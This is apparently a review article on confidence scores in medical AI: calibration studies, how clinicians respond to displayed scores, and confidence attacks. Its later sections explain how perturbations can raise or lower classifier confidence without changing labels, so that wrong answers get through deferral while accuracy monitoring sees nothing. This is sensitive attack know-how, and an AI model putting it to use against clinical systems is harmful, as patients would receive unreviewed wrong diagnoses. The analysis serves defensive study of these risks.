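In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared nine confidence scores on five open-weight models and three sets of questions about medical images. They measured each score's certified coverage, the share of answers a hospital could accept with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee was 95% confidence that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. For each score, they tried 100 thresholds on labelled questions and corrected for the number of attempts, as the clinic with 20 thresholds had to.

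When the models rated their own answers from 0 to 100, no threshold met this guarantee for the five models together on any collection. Token probabilities did best, covering 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, a collection of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. These figures are low partly because one threshold had to suit models of very different accuracy. For each of the three most accurate models separately, the best confidence measure covered 48–55% of SLAKE answers.

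Across all the tests with local labels, thresholds that the researchers chose without the correction for luck broke the 20% limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds.

Probes initially did no better than token probabilities because they had learned from everyday photographs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained one of them, BICR, on half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and used the other half to set the threshold. Coverage rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500 labels, retraining could reduce coverage. For one strong model, using all 500 to set the threshold covered 48.7% of answers, while splitting them between retraining and setting the threshold covered 5.1%. No score qualified for a guarantee at a 5% limit, even after retraining.

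As a check, the team trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer would be right from the text of the question and its category in the collection. It never saw the image or the answer, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original BICR probe did:

| AUROC for right versus wrong answers | Question only | Original BICR | Retrained BICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.786 | 0.695 | 0.835 |
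| GMAI-MMBench, many medical specialties | 0.688 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| PATH-VQA, pathology | 0.782 | 0.589 | 0.831 |

The classifier can do this because some kinds of question are easier than others. It would be useless in the brain MRI test, where every slice came with the same question. A high AUROC on a mixed collection may therefore be a poor guide to how well confidence scores would work in a clinic that uses a model for one task. The retrained probe had learned more than question difficulty, since it certified 37.6% of SLAKE answers, compared with 13.3% for the question-only classifier.

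When the team replaced medical images with unrelated photographs, some answers stayed the same, which suggests that the model hadn't relied on the image. Those answers were less accurate, but no probe, not even a retrained one, gave them lower confidence. The only score that was lower for them was the probability a model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

The guarantees also have limits. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers. The SLAKE figure of 37.6% applies to new questions about images already in the collection, and treating each image as a separate unit lowered it to 30.6%.

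### Asking for confidence can change the diagnosis

Sinhal and colleagues found that the wording of a request for probabilities can make a model's answers less accurate. They asked MedGemma-27b to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types, using one prompt for the three most likely types with probabilities and another for a probability for all nine. On images where both prompts produced a usable response, accuracy was lower with the nine-type prompt, by 14.8 percentage points on the main collection and 13.4 points on images from another centre.

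The nine-type prompt also told the model not to give any commentary, reasoning or chosen answer, an instruction that developers often add so that software can read the output. When Sinhal and colleagues removed that instruction and tested 1,800 images from each source, accuracy rose by about 19 points, and asking for nine probabilities instead of three then made no detectable difference. With the instruction in place, the model had assigned 81% of its usable answers on the main collection to a single tissue type. For 7% of the images, it had given all nine types a probability of zero.

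Three other models lost only 2 to 5 points with the nine-type prompt, so the size of the effect may be specific to MedGemma. MedGemma was also far from ready for clinical use, with an accuracy of 38% on the main collection even with the better prompt. Still, a hospital that adds a request for confidence to a working prompt should retest the diagnoses as well as test the new scores.

On the study's main collection, a single stated percentage ranked right answers above wrong ones 50% of the time, no better than chance. Uncertainty calculated from the three stated probabilities reached 59%, and uncertainty from the token probabilities at the start of the answer reached 72%. At the other centre, the last two measures were much closer, at 68% and 71%.

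### Poor calibration with useful ranking

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases of the mouth. Each model chose among the four diseases using a photograph and clinical details. Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

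Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini had a clearly better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). Claude's high ECE came mostly from underconfidence. Only 8% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence could have added at most 0.08.

The models also labelled their confidence low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% or more):

| Stated confidence | Claude: right answers | Gemini: right answers |
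|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 18 (22%) | No cases |
| Moderate | 92 of 94 (98%) | 52 of 72 (72%) |
| High | 88 of 88 (100%) | 120 of 128 (94%) |

Claude was a better choice than Gemini for deferral, although its ECE was worse. A clinic that deferred Claude's 18 low-confidence cases would have accepted 182 answers, 2 of them wrong. If it had accepted only Gemini's high-confidence answers, it would have accepted 128, 8 of them wrong.

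The task was easier than real diagnosis because every patient had one of four listed diseases and each disease was equally common. Comparing the two models' answers would also have missed many of the errors, because both models mistook the same 12 cases of linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid.

### Recalibrating stated confidence

A clinic can treat a language model's stated confidence as a raw score and correct it with local data. *ConfTriage*, a system by Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), does this for lung nodules, small spots on CT scans that may be cancer. A language model reads a description of the nodule's size, position, edges and texture, and states its confidence. Platt scaling then converts this confidence into a probability of cancer. If the probability is at most 22% or at least 78%, the system uses the language model's answer. Otherwise, it uses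 the answer from a network trained on images.

On 955 nodules, the combined system was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the image network alone and 83.0% for the best language model alone. Platt scaling cut expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.042 and raised the share of cases decided by the language model from 65.5% to 76.5%, with almost no change in the system's overall performance. Stated confidence can therefore be useful when a developer has labelled cases to correct it with.

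However, the language model was given descriptions based on radiologists' ratings of each nodule rather than the scans themselves, so a radiologist had already done much of the interpretation. The reference labels were also radiologists' ratings of how likely cancer was, rather than biopsy results. Islam and colleagues left out nodules with a middling rating, the cases in which a doctor would most need a reliable score.

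### Tests of newer and stronger models

*Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (Gu, Wyss and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration improves as language models develop, and that implicit confidence was at least as well calibrated as explicit confidence. But other tests of recent models suggest that stated confidence still distinguishes poorly between right and wrong answers.

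In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the older GPT-4o-mini all averaged a confidence of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5. Their ratings correlated only weakly with dermatologists' confidence in the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). When Gemini gave its top rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports a similar problem with heart recordings, where Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

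The radiology benchmark RadLE included stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. It scored 16 models on 200 cases, combining accuracy and confidence, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. The combined score doesn't show how much of that gap came from wrong diagnoses and how much from misplaced confidence.

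Outside medicine, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that 72% of 167 wrong answers from six companies' models had a stated confidence of 80 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

The best recent results come from decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a confidence figure. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them on 1,273 questions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 answers a probability of at least 90%, and only 2.7% of those were wrong. At the same threshold, JEV 1.13 had an error rate of 1.7% on 877 answers, and Solar Decide had an error rate of 10.8% on 1,017.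 Solar Decide's error rate was higher than its probabilities implied, so probabilities from decision models also need checking. All the questions came with a fixed list of answers, which clinicians don't have when they see patients.

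## How do clinicians respond to confidence scores?

People tend to follow an AI system's advice more often when it shows a high confidence score than when it shows a low one. This improves decisions if the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer shown with high confidence. The clearest measurements come from studies of the public, because many studies of doctors tested wrong advice without varying the confidence shown with it.

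### Following wrong answers and overruling right ones

Doctors can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by overruling it when it is right. A displayed confidence score reduces both errors only if it changes what doctors do in those cases.

Suppose a doctor and a classifier disagree about whether 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and the classifier is right on 60 of them. A doctor who always follows it gets 60 right, and one who never does gets 40. Now suppose the classifier's confidence score is high for 50 of its 60 right answers and for only 10 of its 40 wrong ones. A doctor who follows only the high-scoring answers gets 80 right, 50 by following the classifier and 30 by overruling it. If seeing the scores only makes the doctor trust every answer more, the doctor can get at most 60 right.

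Clinicians both under-rely and over-rely on AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found mostly under-reliance among dermatologists. They switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and it was wrong. The advice therefore corrected 139 diagnoses and made 82 correct ones wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a study of melanoma images, dermatologists switched more often, in 46% of the cases where only the classifier was right.

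In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays relied much too heavily on AI. Their false negative rate was 2.7% without AI and 20.7–33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Their false positive rate rose from 51.4% to 80.5–86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports that mammogram readers were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the same images mislead both software and people.

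General scepticism about AI may not protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality, yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses significantly worse regardless of its label.

AI advice can still do more good than harm. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found that AI advice led inexperienced residents to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and change 1.5% from right to wrong.

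### An experiment on 272 people

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. In a non-medical task, 272 US adults recruited online guessed from details such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after every answer whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

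| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than the group without AI, and the improvement was small. Anyone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 80%, and the group that saw a confidence score got only about one more case in 40 right than that.

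*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and recommends showing how well a system did on similar past cases, an idea close to Cabitza's local predictive value. It describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support that claim less strongly. The confidence score did slightly better overall, and people were more likely to accept confident errors with either display than when they saw the answer alone.

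Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that four had low confidence and four had misleadingly high confidence. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right would accept the AI's answer.

| | Answer only | With confidence score | With accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (32 cases) | 93% | 97% | 97% |
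| AI wrong, low confidence (4 cases) | 61% | 49% | 47% |
| AI wrong, high confidence (4 cases) | 85% | 94% | 91% |

The difference between 94% and 91% could easily be due to chance. For this participant, showing the confidence score gained about 1.1 cases by increasing acceptance of right answers and 0.5 by reducing acceptance of low-confidence errors, but lost about 0.4 by increasing acceptance of high-confidence errors. The display would help more if the system's errors mostly had low scores, and could do harm if the system made more high-confidence errors.

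### Experiments with clinicians

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasounds with an AI that was right 81% of the time. Seeing a score below 90%, rather than no score, lowered their trust in the AI by 0.16 points and their agreement with it by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. They also took longer over those images. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although the paper's summary states that they substantially increased trust.

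The summary also states that high scores led to over-reliance and worse diagnoses, but the results behind this probably contain a mistake. Accuracy reportedly fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores, which was statistically significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with low scores, which was not (p = 0.675). Both results can be correct only if the low-score estimate is about 30 times as uncertain as the high-score one. Swapping either the two p-values or the two drops would make the uncertainties almost equal, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell with high scores or with low ones.

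Even without that problem, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the score itself. The scores came from the model, so images with low scores were probably harder, and clinicians might have hesitated over them anyway.

A similar difficulty affects a study by Jiyoung Song's team in South Korea, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that readers used the advice much better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). But the team didn't assign confidence at random, and it used one set-up that was right in 76% of cases and another that was right in 27%. Some of the association may exist because confident answers were more often correct.

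The explanation shown with an answer can also lead clinicians to rely too much on that answer. In Song's study, better-written explanations raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 71%. For one patient with a chest wall mass, the model gave a persuasive explanation for the wrong type of tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting wrong suggestions by 46%.

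*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer to testing how clinicians respond to a false score. Twenty radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times as high for advanced residents as for those early in training. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, for example, advanced residents would follow about 8%. Advanced residents also gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the others. With only 20 residents, the size of the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.03 to 0.30).

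*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young doctors as the most vulnerable. It recommends adding confidence measurements to the decision process, but it didn't test whether they help.

### Physicians who saw that the AI was wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system's outputs don't match what happens to patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

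The patients' labels were meaningless. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
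|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. One likely reason is that following the label left them with little evidence against it. With the working drug, they treated so many "highly sensitive" patients that they saw only about three untreated ones on average, so they had little chance to learn how such patients would do without it.

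These experiments tested how physicians respond to wrong advice shown as a label with no confidence score, so the results don't show whether a low score would have made them more careful. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians had no other information about the disease and knew nothing about how the AI worked. Their lack of information explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they had seen.

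### Doctors are overconfident too

Doctors who overrule a confidence score rely on their own certainty, which can be just as misleading. Researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel asked 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals to each judge whether 48 bone X-rays of varying difficulty showed a tumour. On the hardest cases, about 37% of their diagnoses were right, while their average confidence was about 80%, according to the Hebrew article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026).

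Guessing between "tumour" and "normal" would be right half the time, so these X-rays must have misled people. If the researchers identified the hard cases by how many participants got them wrong, the low accuracy is partly a result of that choice. The high confidence is still a problem, because a doctor who feels 80% sure may not ask a colleague, order another scan or take an AI's disagreement seriously.

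*Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review written for radiology training, found that physicians' self-assessments correlated only weakly with outside assessments. Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence, especially among less competent physicians. These physicians, who most need a reliable confidence score, may therefore be the least likely to recognise when they need it.

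Radiologists still outscored every model on RadLE, the test that rewards both accuracy and well-placed confidence, so these findings don't show that an AI's confidence is a better guide than a doctor's. Seeing an AI's answer may not raise doctors' confidence much. In the melanoma study, the dermatologists' average confidence was 65.0% without the classifier and 66.8% with it.

### Other ways to show uncertainty

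Most clinical tools that express uncertainty give only a probability, such as "risk 70%". In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 papers, each describing a tool that clinicians or the public could already use. Ninety of the tools expressed uncertainty, and 68 of those gave only a probability.

A tool can present the same number as a count of people. QRISK3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, gives the number of people out of 100 with the same risk factors who would be likely to have one, and shows the 100 people as icons. This makes clear that the figure describes a group, but it doesn't make a badly calibrated figure more accurate.

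Other tools replace the number with a category such as "high risk", which hides how close a patient is to the cut-off. Gray and colleagues found that only 35 papers explained how their tool assigned categories, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs.

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that a single score is opaque to clinicians because it doesn't show why the system is uncertain. A blurred scan, a kind of patient missing from the training data and an unstable model call for different responses. A doctor can repeat a blurred scan, but a new scan won't help if the model has never learned from similar patients. Knowing the cause could plausibly help, but Fan offers no experiment showing that clinicians decide better with this information. Song's results are a reason for caution, since persuasive explanations made wrong answers harder to reject.

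*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) examined how the presentation of uncertainty affects people classifying cases as benign or malignant. On their own, participants were right 53% of the time. After they saw the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. For two of the three cases the AI misclassified, most participants had initially been right, so they often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

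### What a false score could do

The effect of a falsely high score depends on whether a doctor sees the case. In a clinic that accepts high-scoring answers automatically, the score can let an answer through without a doctor's review. If a doctor sees the answer and the score, the false score only makes the doctor more likely to accept the answer.

In Behzad and colleagues' study, showing high confidence multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 2.8 compared with showing no score, and showing low confidence multiplied them by 0.61. As a rough estimate, if both effects apply to the same case, changing its score from low to high would multiply the odds by about 4.6. Acceptance of wrong answers would then rise from 49% with low confidence to about 82% with high confidence.

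The effects of 2.8 and 0.61 are measurements, but the rise to 82% is an inference, because the confident and unconfident errors were different cases and nobody tested the same case with different scores. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so applying the figure to clinicians requires a further assumption. Experienced doctors may be harder to sway, as the advanced residents were.

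The studies of wrong advice don't measure the effect of a confidence attack. Radiologists' false negative rate rose from 2.7% without AI to as much as 33.0% when they were shown a wrong AI finding. A confidence attack changes only the confidence score and leaves the label as it was, so its additional effect could be much smaller.

There is less evidence about falsely low scores. Clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study trusted low-scoring answers slightly less and took longer over them, which suggests that an attacker could slow doctors down and lead them to overrule some correct answers by lowering the scores. In the hypothetical X-ray clinic, which sorts cases automatically, an attacker who pushed 200 of the 784 correct accepted answers below the 0.9 threshold would double the number of X-rays sent to doctors, from 200 to 400.

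Clinicians probably can't rely on experience to detect false scores. Participants in Behzad and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every case and still accepted most confident errors. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw each patient's outcome immediately and still believed the labels. In a real clinic, a doctor may not learn the outcome for months, if at all.

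## Can an attacker change the confidence without changing the diagnosis?

An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer, at least on everyday photographs. In the strongest experiments, confidence attacks (which some papers call calibration attacks) made image classifiers more confident in almost all their wrong answers than in their right ones, without changing their accuracy. The experiments that established the idea didn't use medical images, so they explain how the attack works but don't measure how well it would work in a hospital.

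### Moving a case without crossing the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is where its two leading categories tie. If there are only two categories, their logits are equal there and the confidence is 50%. The further an image lies from the boundary, the larger the gap between the logits and the higher the confidence. An ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the diagnosis by pushing an image across the boundary. A confidence attack moves the image closer to the boundary or further from it without crossing it, so the confidence changes but the diagnosis stays the same.

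The hypothetical X-ray clinic accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. The table shows how far an attacker would have to move the gap for different purposes.

| Attacker's aim | Gap before | Gap after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a right answer from 0.93 to just under 0.90, so that it goes to a doctor | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Raise a wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.90, so that the clinic accepts it | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
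| Turn a right answer at 0.93 into a wrong one | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Turn a right answer at 0.93 into a wrong one at 0.90, so that the clinic accepts it | 2.6 | −2.2 | 4.8 |

For small perturbations, the movement is roughly proportional to how much the attacker changes each pixel, so a shorter movement needs a fainter change. Flipping a label achieves little by itself in this clinic, because an image that has only just crossed the boundary has a confidence barely above 0.5 and goes to a doctor. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to push the image well past the boundary. If the attacker instead finds an error the classifier has already made and raises its score, the movement needed is less than half as large.

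This advantage doesn't always hold, because a right answer at 0.60 is so close to the boundary that a movement of 0.4 would flip it. But Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a confidence attack can also succeed partially. It does some harm as soon as one wrong answer scores higher than one right answer, whereas an attack on the label fails if the image doesn't cross the boundary.

### The attacked X-ray clinic

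Suppose an attacker raises the scores of 40 wrong answers that the clinic would have deferred and lowers the scores of 40 right answers that it would have accepted.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong among accepted | 16 (2%) | 56 (7%) |
| Deferred to a doctor | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong among deferred | 84 (42%) | 44 (22%) |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 cases | 90% | 90% |

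A clinic that monitors accuracy by comparing the classifier's labels with the final diagnoses would count 900 correct labels both before and after the attack. The doctors' workload wouldn't change either. Only the error rate among accepted cases would reveal the attack, and the clinic learns that rate only if it checks those cases separately. If an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the total penalty for errors and deferrals rises from 360 to 760.

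This attacker has to know which answers are wrong. An attacker who doesn't know could raise every score above the threshold, and the clinic would then accept all 100 errors. But the clinic would also stop deferring X-rays to doctors, who would quickly notice.

An attacker who doesn't know the correct diagnoses can attack more subtly by using the classifier's own confidence as a guide. Deferred answers are wrong much more often than accepted ones, so raising the confidence of 40 random deferred cases and lowering that of 40 random accepted cases, enough to swap the two groups, would keep coverage at 80% but double selective risk to about 4%. Swapping all 200 deferred cases with 200 random accepted ones would raise it to about 12%, which is worse than the 10% the clinic would get by accepting everything. This attack does more damage when the scores are better at ranking correct diagnoses above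 incorrect ones.

### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

The idea goes back to Galil and El-Yaniv's 2021 experiments on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Their attack lowered the model's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones. If a perturbation would have changed the model's answer, the attack used a fainter perturbation.

In the harder setting, the attacker could see only the target network's predicted labels and so had to compute the perturbations on other networks. The table shows the average selective risk (the area under the risk-coverage curve).

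| Confidence score | Before | After | With random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 0.064 | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Softmax, one VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.298 | 0.265 |
| Dropout sampling, one VGG16 | 0.086 | 0.261 | 0.268 |

After the attack, three of the four scores were worse than random numbers, and dropout sampling was about as good as random. The ResNet50 figures are the highest, probably because the attacker's stand-in networks were also ResNet50s. With stand-ins of other designs, the ensemble's average selective risk reached 0.291 instead of 0.381.

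Ensembles and dropout sampling weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Larger ensembles resisted it better than smaller ones. Running the dropout network 30 times instead of 10 made no clear difference.

An attacker with full knowledge of the network did much more damage. For a network called EfficientNet-B0, which is wrong on 22.3% of the photographs, average selective risk rose from 0.069 to 0.553. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer above every right one. Selective risk is then 100% until coverage reaches the overall error rate e, and falls gradually to e after that. The average is

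e × (1 + ln(1/e)),

which is 0.558 for this network. The attack had reversed the ranking almost completely. A user who accepted only the 20% most confident answers would have got nearly all wrong ones.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate part that learns which cases to reject. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, again with full knowledge of the network. In one version, which accepted 78% of the images, the attack raised the selective risk (the error rate among accepted images) from 0.7% to 8.3%. The network was wrong on 6.5% of all the images, so practically all its errors were among those it accepted. Attacking the ordinary softmax score did slightly more damage than attacking the part that decides what to reject, so the specialised rejection mechanism offered no protection here.

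Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the attack needs the true label of every image, which makes it harder to use on a large scale. They suggest that an attacker could get the labels from another accurate model instead. An attacker might also not care which labels are true. Someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" decision and lower that of every "reject". In the X-ray clinic, an attacker could raise the confidence of every "healthy" label, so that no doctor saw the patients whose pneumonia the classifier had missed.

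### Four forms of attack

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four forms of confidence attack. The table shows what each would do to the X-ray clinic if it worked perfectly on all 1,000 cases.

| Form | What the attacker does | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lowers every score | 0 | None |
| Overconfidence | Raises every score | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
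| Maximum miscalibration | Raises wrong answers, lowers right ones | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Random confidence | Gives every case a random score from 0.5 to 1 | About 200 | About 20 (10%) |

An underconfidence attack lets no wrong answers through, but it gives doctors five times as many X-rays to read. A random confidence attack produces scores that look more plausible than a long run of 50s and 100s, but they no longer indicate how likely a diagnosis is to be correct. At full strength, all four forms of attack would noticeably change the number of deferrals. Swapping 40 cases for 40 others is a limited version of maximum miscalibration, and it is harder to notice because it doesn't change that number.

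Obadinma and colleagues tested the four forms against a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 categories. The attacker could see the network's scores but not its inner workings. The network's accuracy was 88.1% before and after each attack.

| | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.052 | 91.6% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% |
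| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% |

The maximum miscalibration attack also raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.419 on photographs of German traffic signs. Larger networks were not consistently safer, although attacking them usually took more attempts. Heat maps showing which image regions led to each label barely changed, so a user checking them would probably see nothing wrong.

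ECE is a poor guide to which of these attacks is most dangerous. The overconfidence attack raised it the least, because most of the answers were right and high scores were appropriate for them. But average confidence was 99.6%, so hardly any answers, right or wrong, would fall below a clinic's threshold. On a transformer that had been underconfident, the same attack lowered ECE from 0.064 to 0.043, so anyone monitoring only ECE would have thought the model had improved.

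### The largest possible calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues prove that a maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the classifier's accuracy and K is the number of categories. Their proof treats right and wrong answers separately.

The right answers make up a share q of all cases, and their accuracy is 1. The attacker wants the model's confidence in these answers to be as low as possible. Confidence is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be below 1/K. The gap between accuracy and confidence is therefore at most 1 − 1/K, and these cases add at most q × (1 − 1/K) to ECE.

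The wrong answers make up the remaining share, 1 − q, and their accuracy is 0. The attacker can raise their confidence to 1 at most, so they add at most 1 − q. The total is

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

Putting right and wrong answers in the same confidence group can't raise the figure, because underconfidence in the right answers would offset overconfidence in the wrong ones.

For the X-ray clinic, with an accuracy of 0.9 and two categories, the limit is 1 − 0.9/2, or 0.55. For the CIFAR-100 network, it is 1 − 0.881/100, or 0.991, well above the 0.606 the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts they allowed per image.

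*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. The attack lowers confidence by closing the gap between the two most likely categories. Once these tie at, say, 45% each, the attack can't lower confidence any further, even though with 100 categories it could in principle fall to 1%. This limitation disappears when a classifier has only two categories, such as "pneumonia" and "healthy", because they tie at 50%, the lowest possible confidence.

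### Why lowering a score is easier than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues also compared raising and lowering confidence on images that started with similar scores. They tried to move each score up or down by ten percentage points and counted the queries, the number of times the attack had to obtain scores from the network.

| Network and starting confidence | Average queries to lower | Average queries to raise |
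|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Transformer, 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Transformer, 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

The shape of the softmax probably explains much of this. Near 100%, confidence rises more and more slowly as the gap between the logits grows. With two categories, the gap must shrink by 0.8 to lower a score from 90% to 80%, but it must grow by 2.4, three times as much, to raise the score from 90% to 99%. Starting from 80%, lowering the score to 70% takes a change of 0.5 and raising it to 90% takes 0.8, a ratio of about 1.5. The ResNet-50 results at 80% have the same ratio.

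The transformer's results are far more lopsided than this calculation predicts, so something else must contribute. One possible reason is that an attacker can lower confidence by strengthening any of the 99 other categories, but has to suppress all of them to raise it.

Either way, it should be easier to overload doctors with correct diagnoses to review than to get wrong ones accepted. The overconfidence attack did need fewer queries than the underconfidence attack across all the ResNet-50 test images, but only because most of them already had scores near 100%.

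### Attacks that need no true labels

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an attacker who ignores whether an answer is right. This attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise γ × U(x + δ), with the size of δ below a fixed limit.

Here x is the image, δ is the perturbation and U is the model's uncertainty about the perturbed image. Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which undermines the system's integrity because people trust answers they should question. Setting γ to −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which undermines its availability because people have to check every answer or stop using the system.

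The formula allows the label to change, but the most effective version of the attack pushed each image further towards the category the network already favoured, and accuracy didn't fall. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. Their attacker had full knowledge of the networks, which classified CIFAR-10 images.

Ledda and colleagues found ensembles to be the least robust of the methods they compared, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. The two teams used different measures. Ledda and colleagues measured how close to zero an attacker could push the disagreement among an ensemble's five networks, and found that it fell to about a hundredth of the level that remained with dropout sampling. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how much an attack worsened the ranking of cases by uncertainty. The ranking matters more for deferral. If an attack divided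 every patient's uncertainty by 100, the order would stay the same, and a clinic that defers the most uncertain fifth would still defer the same patients.

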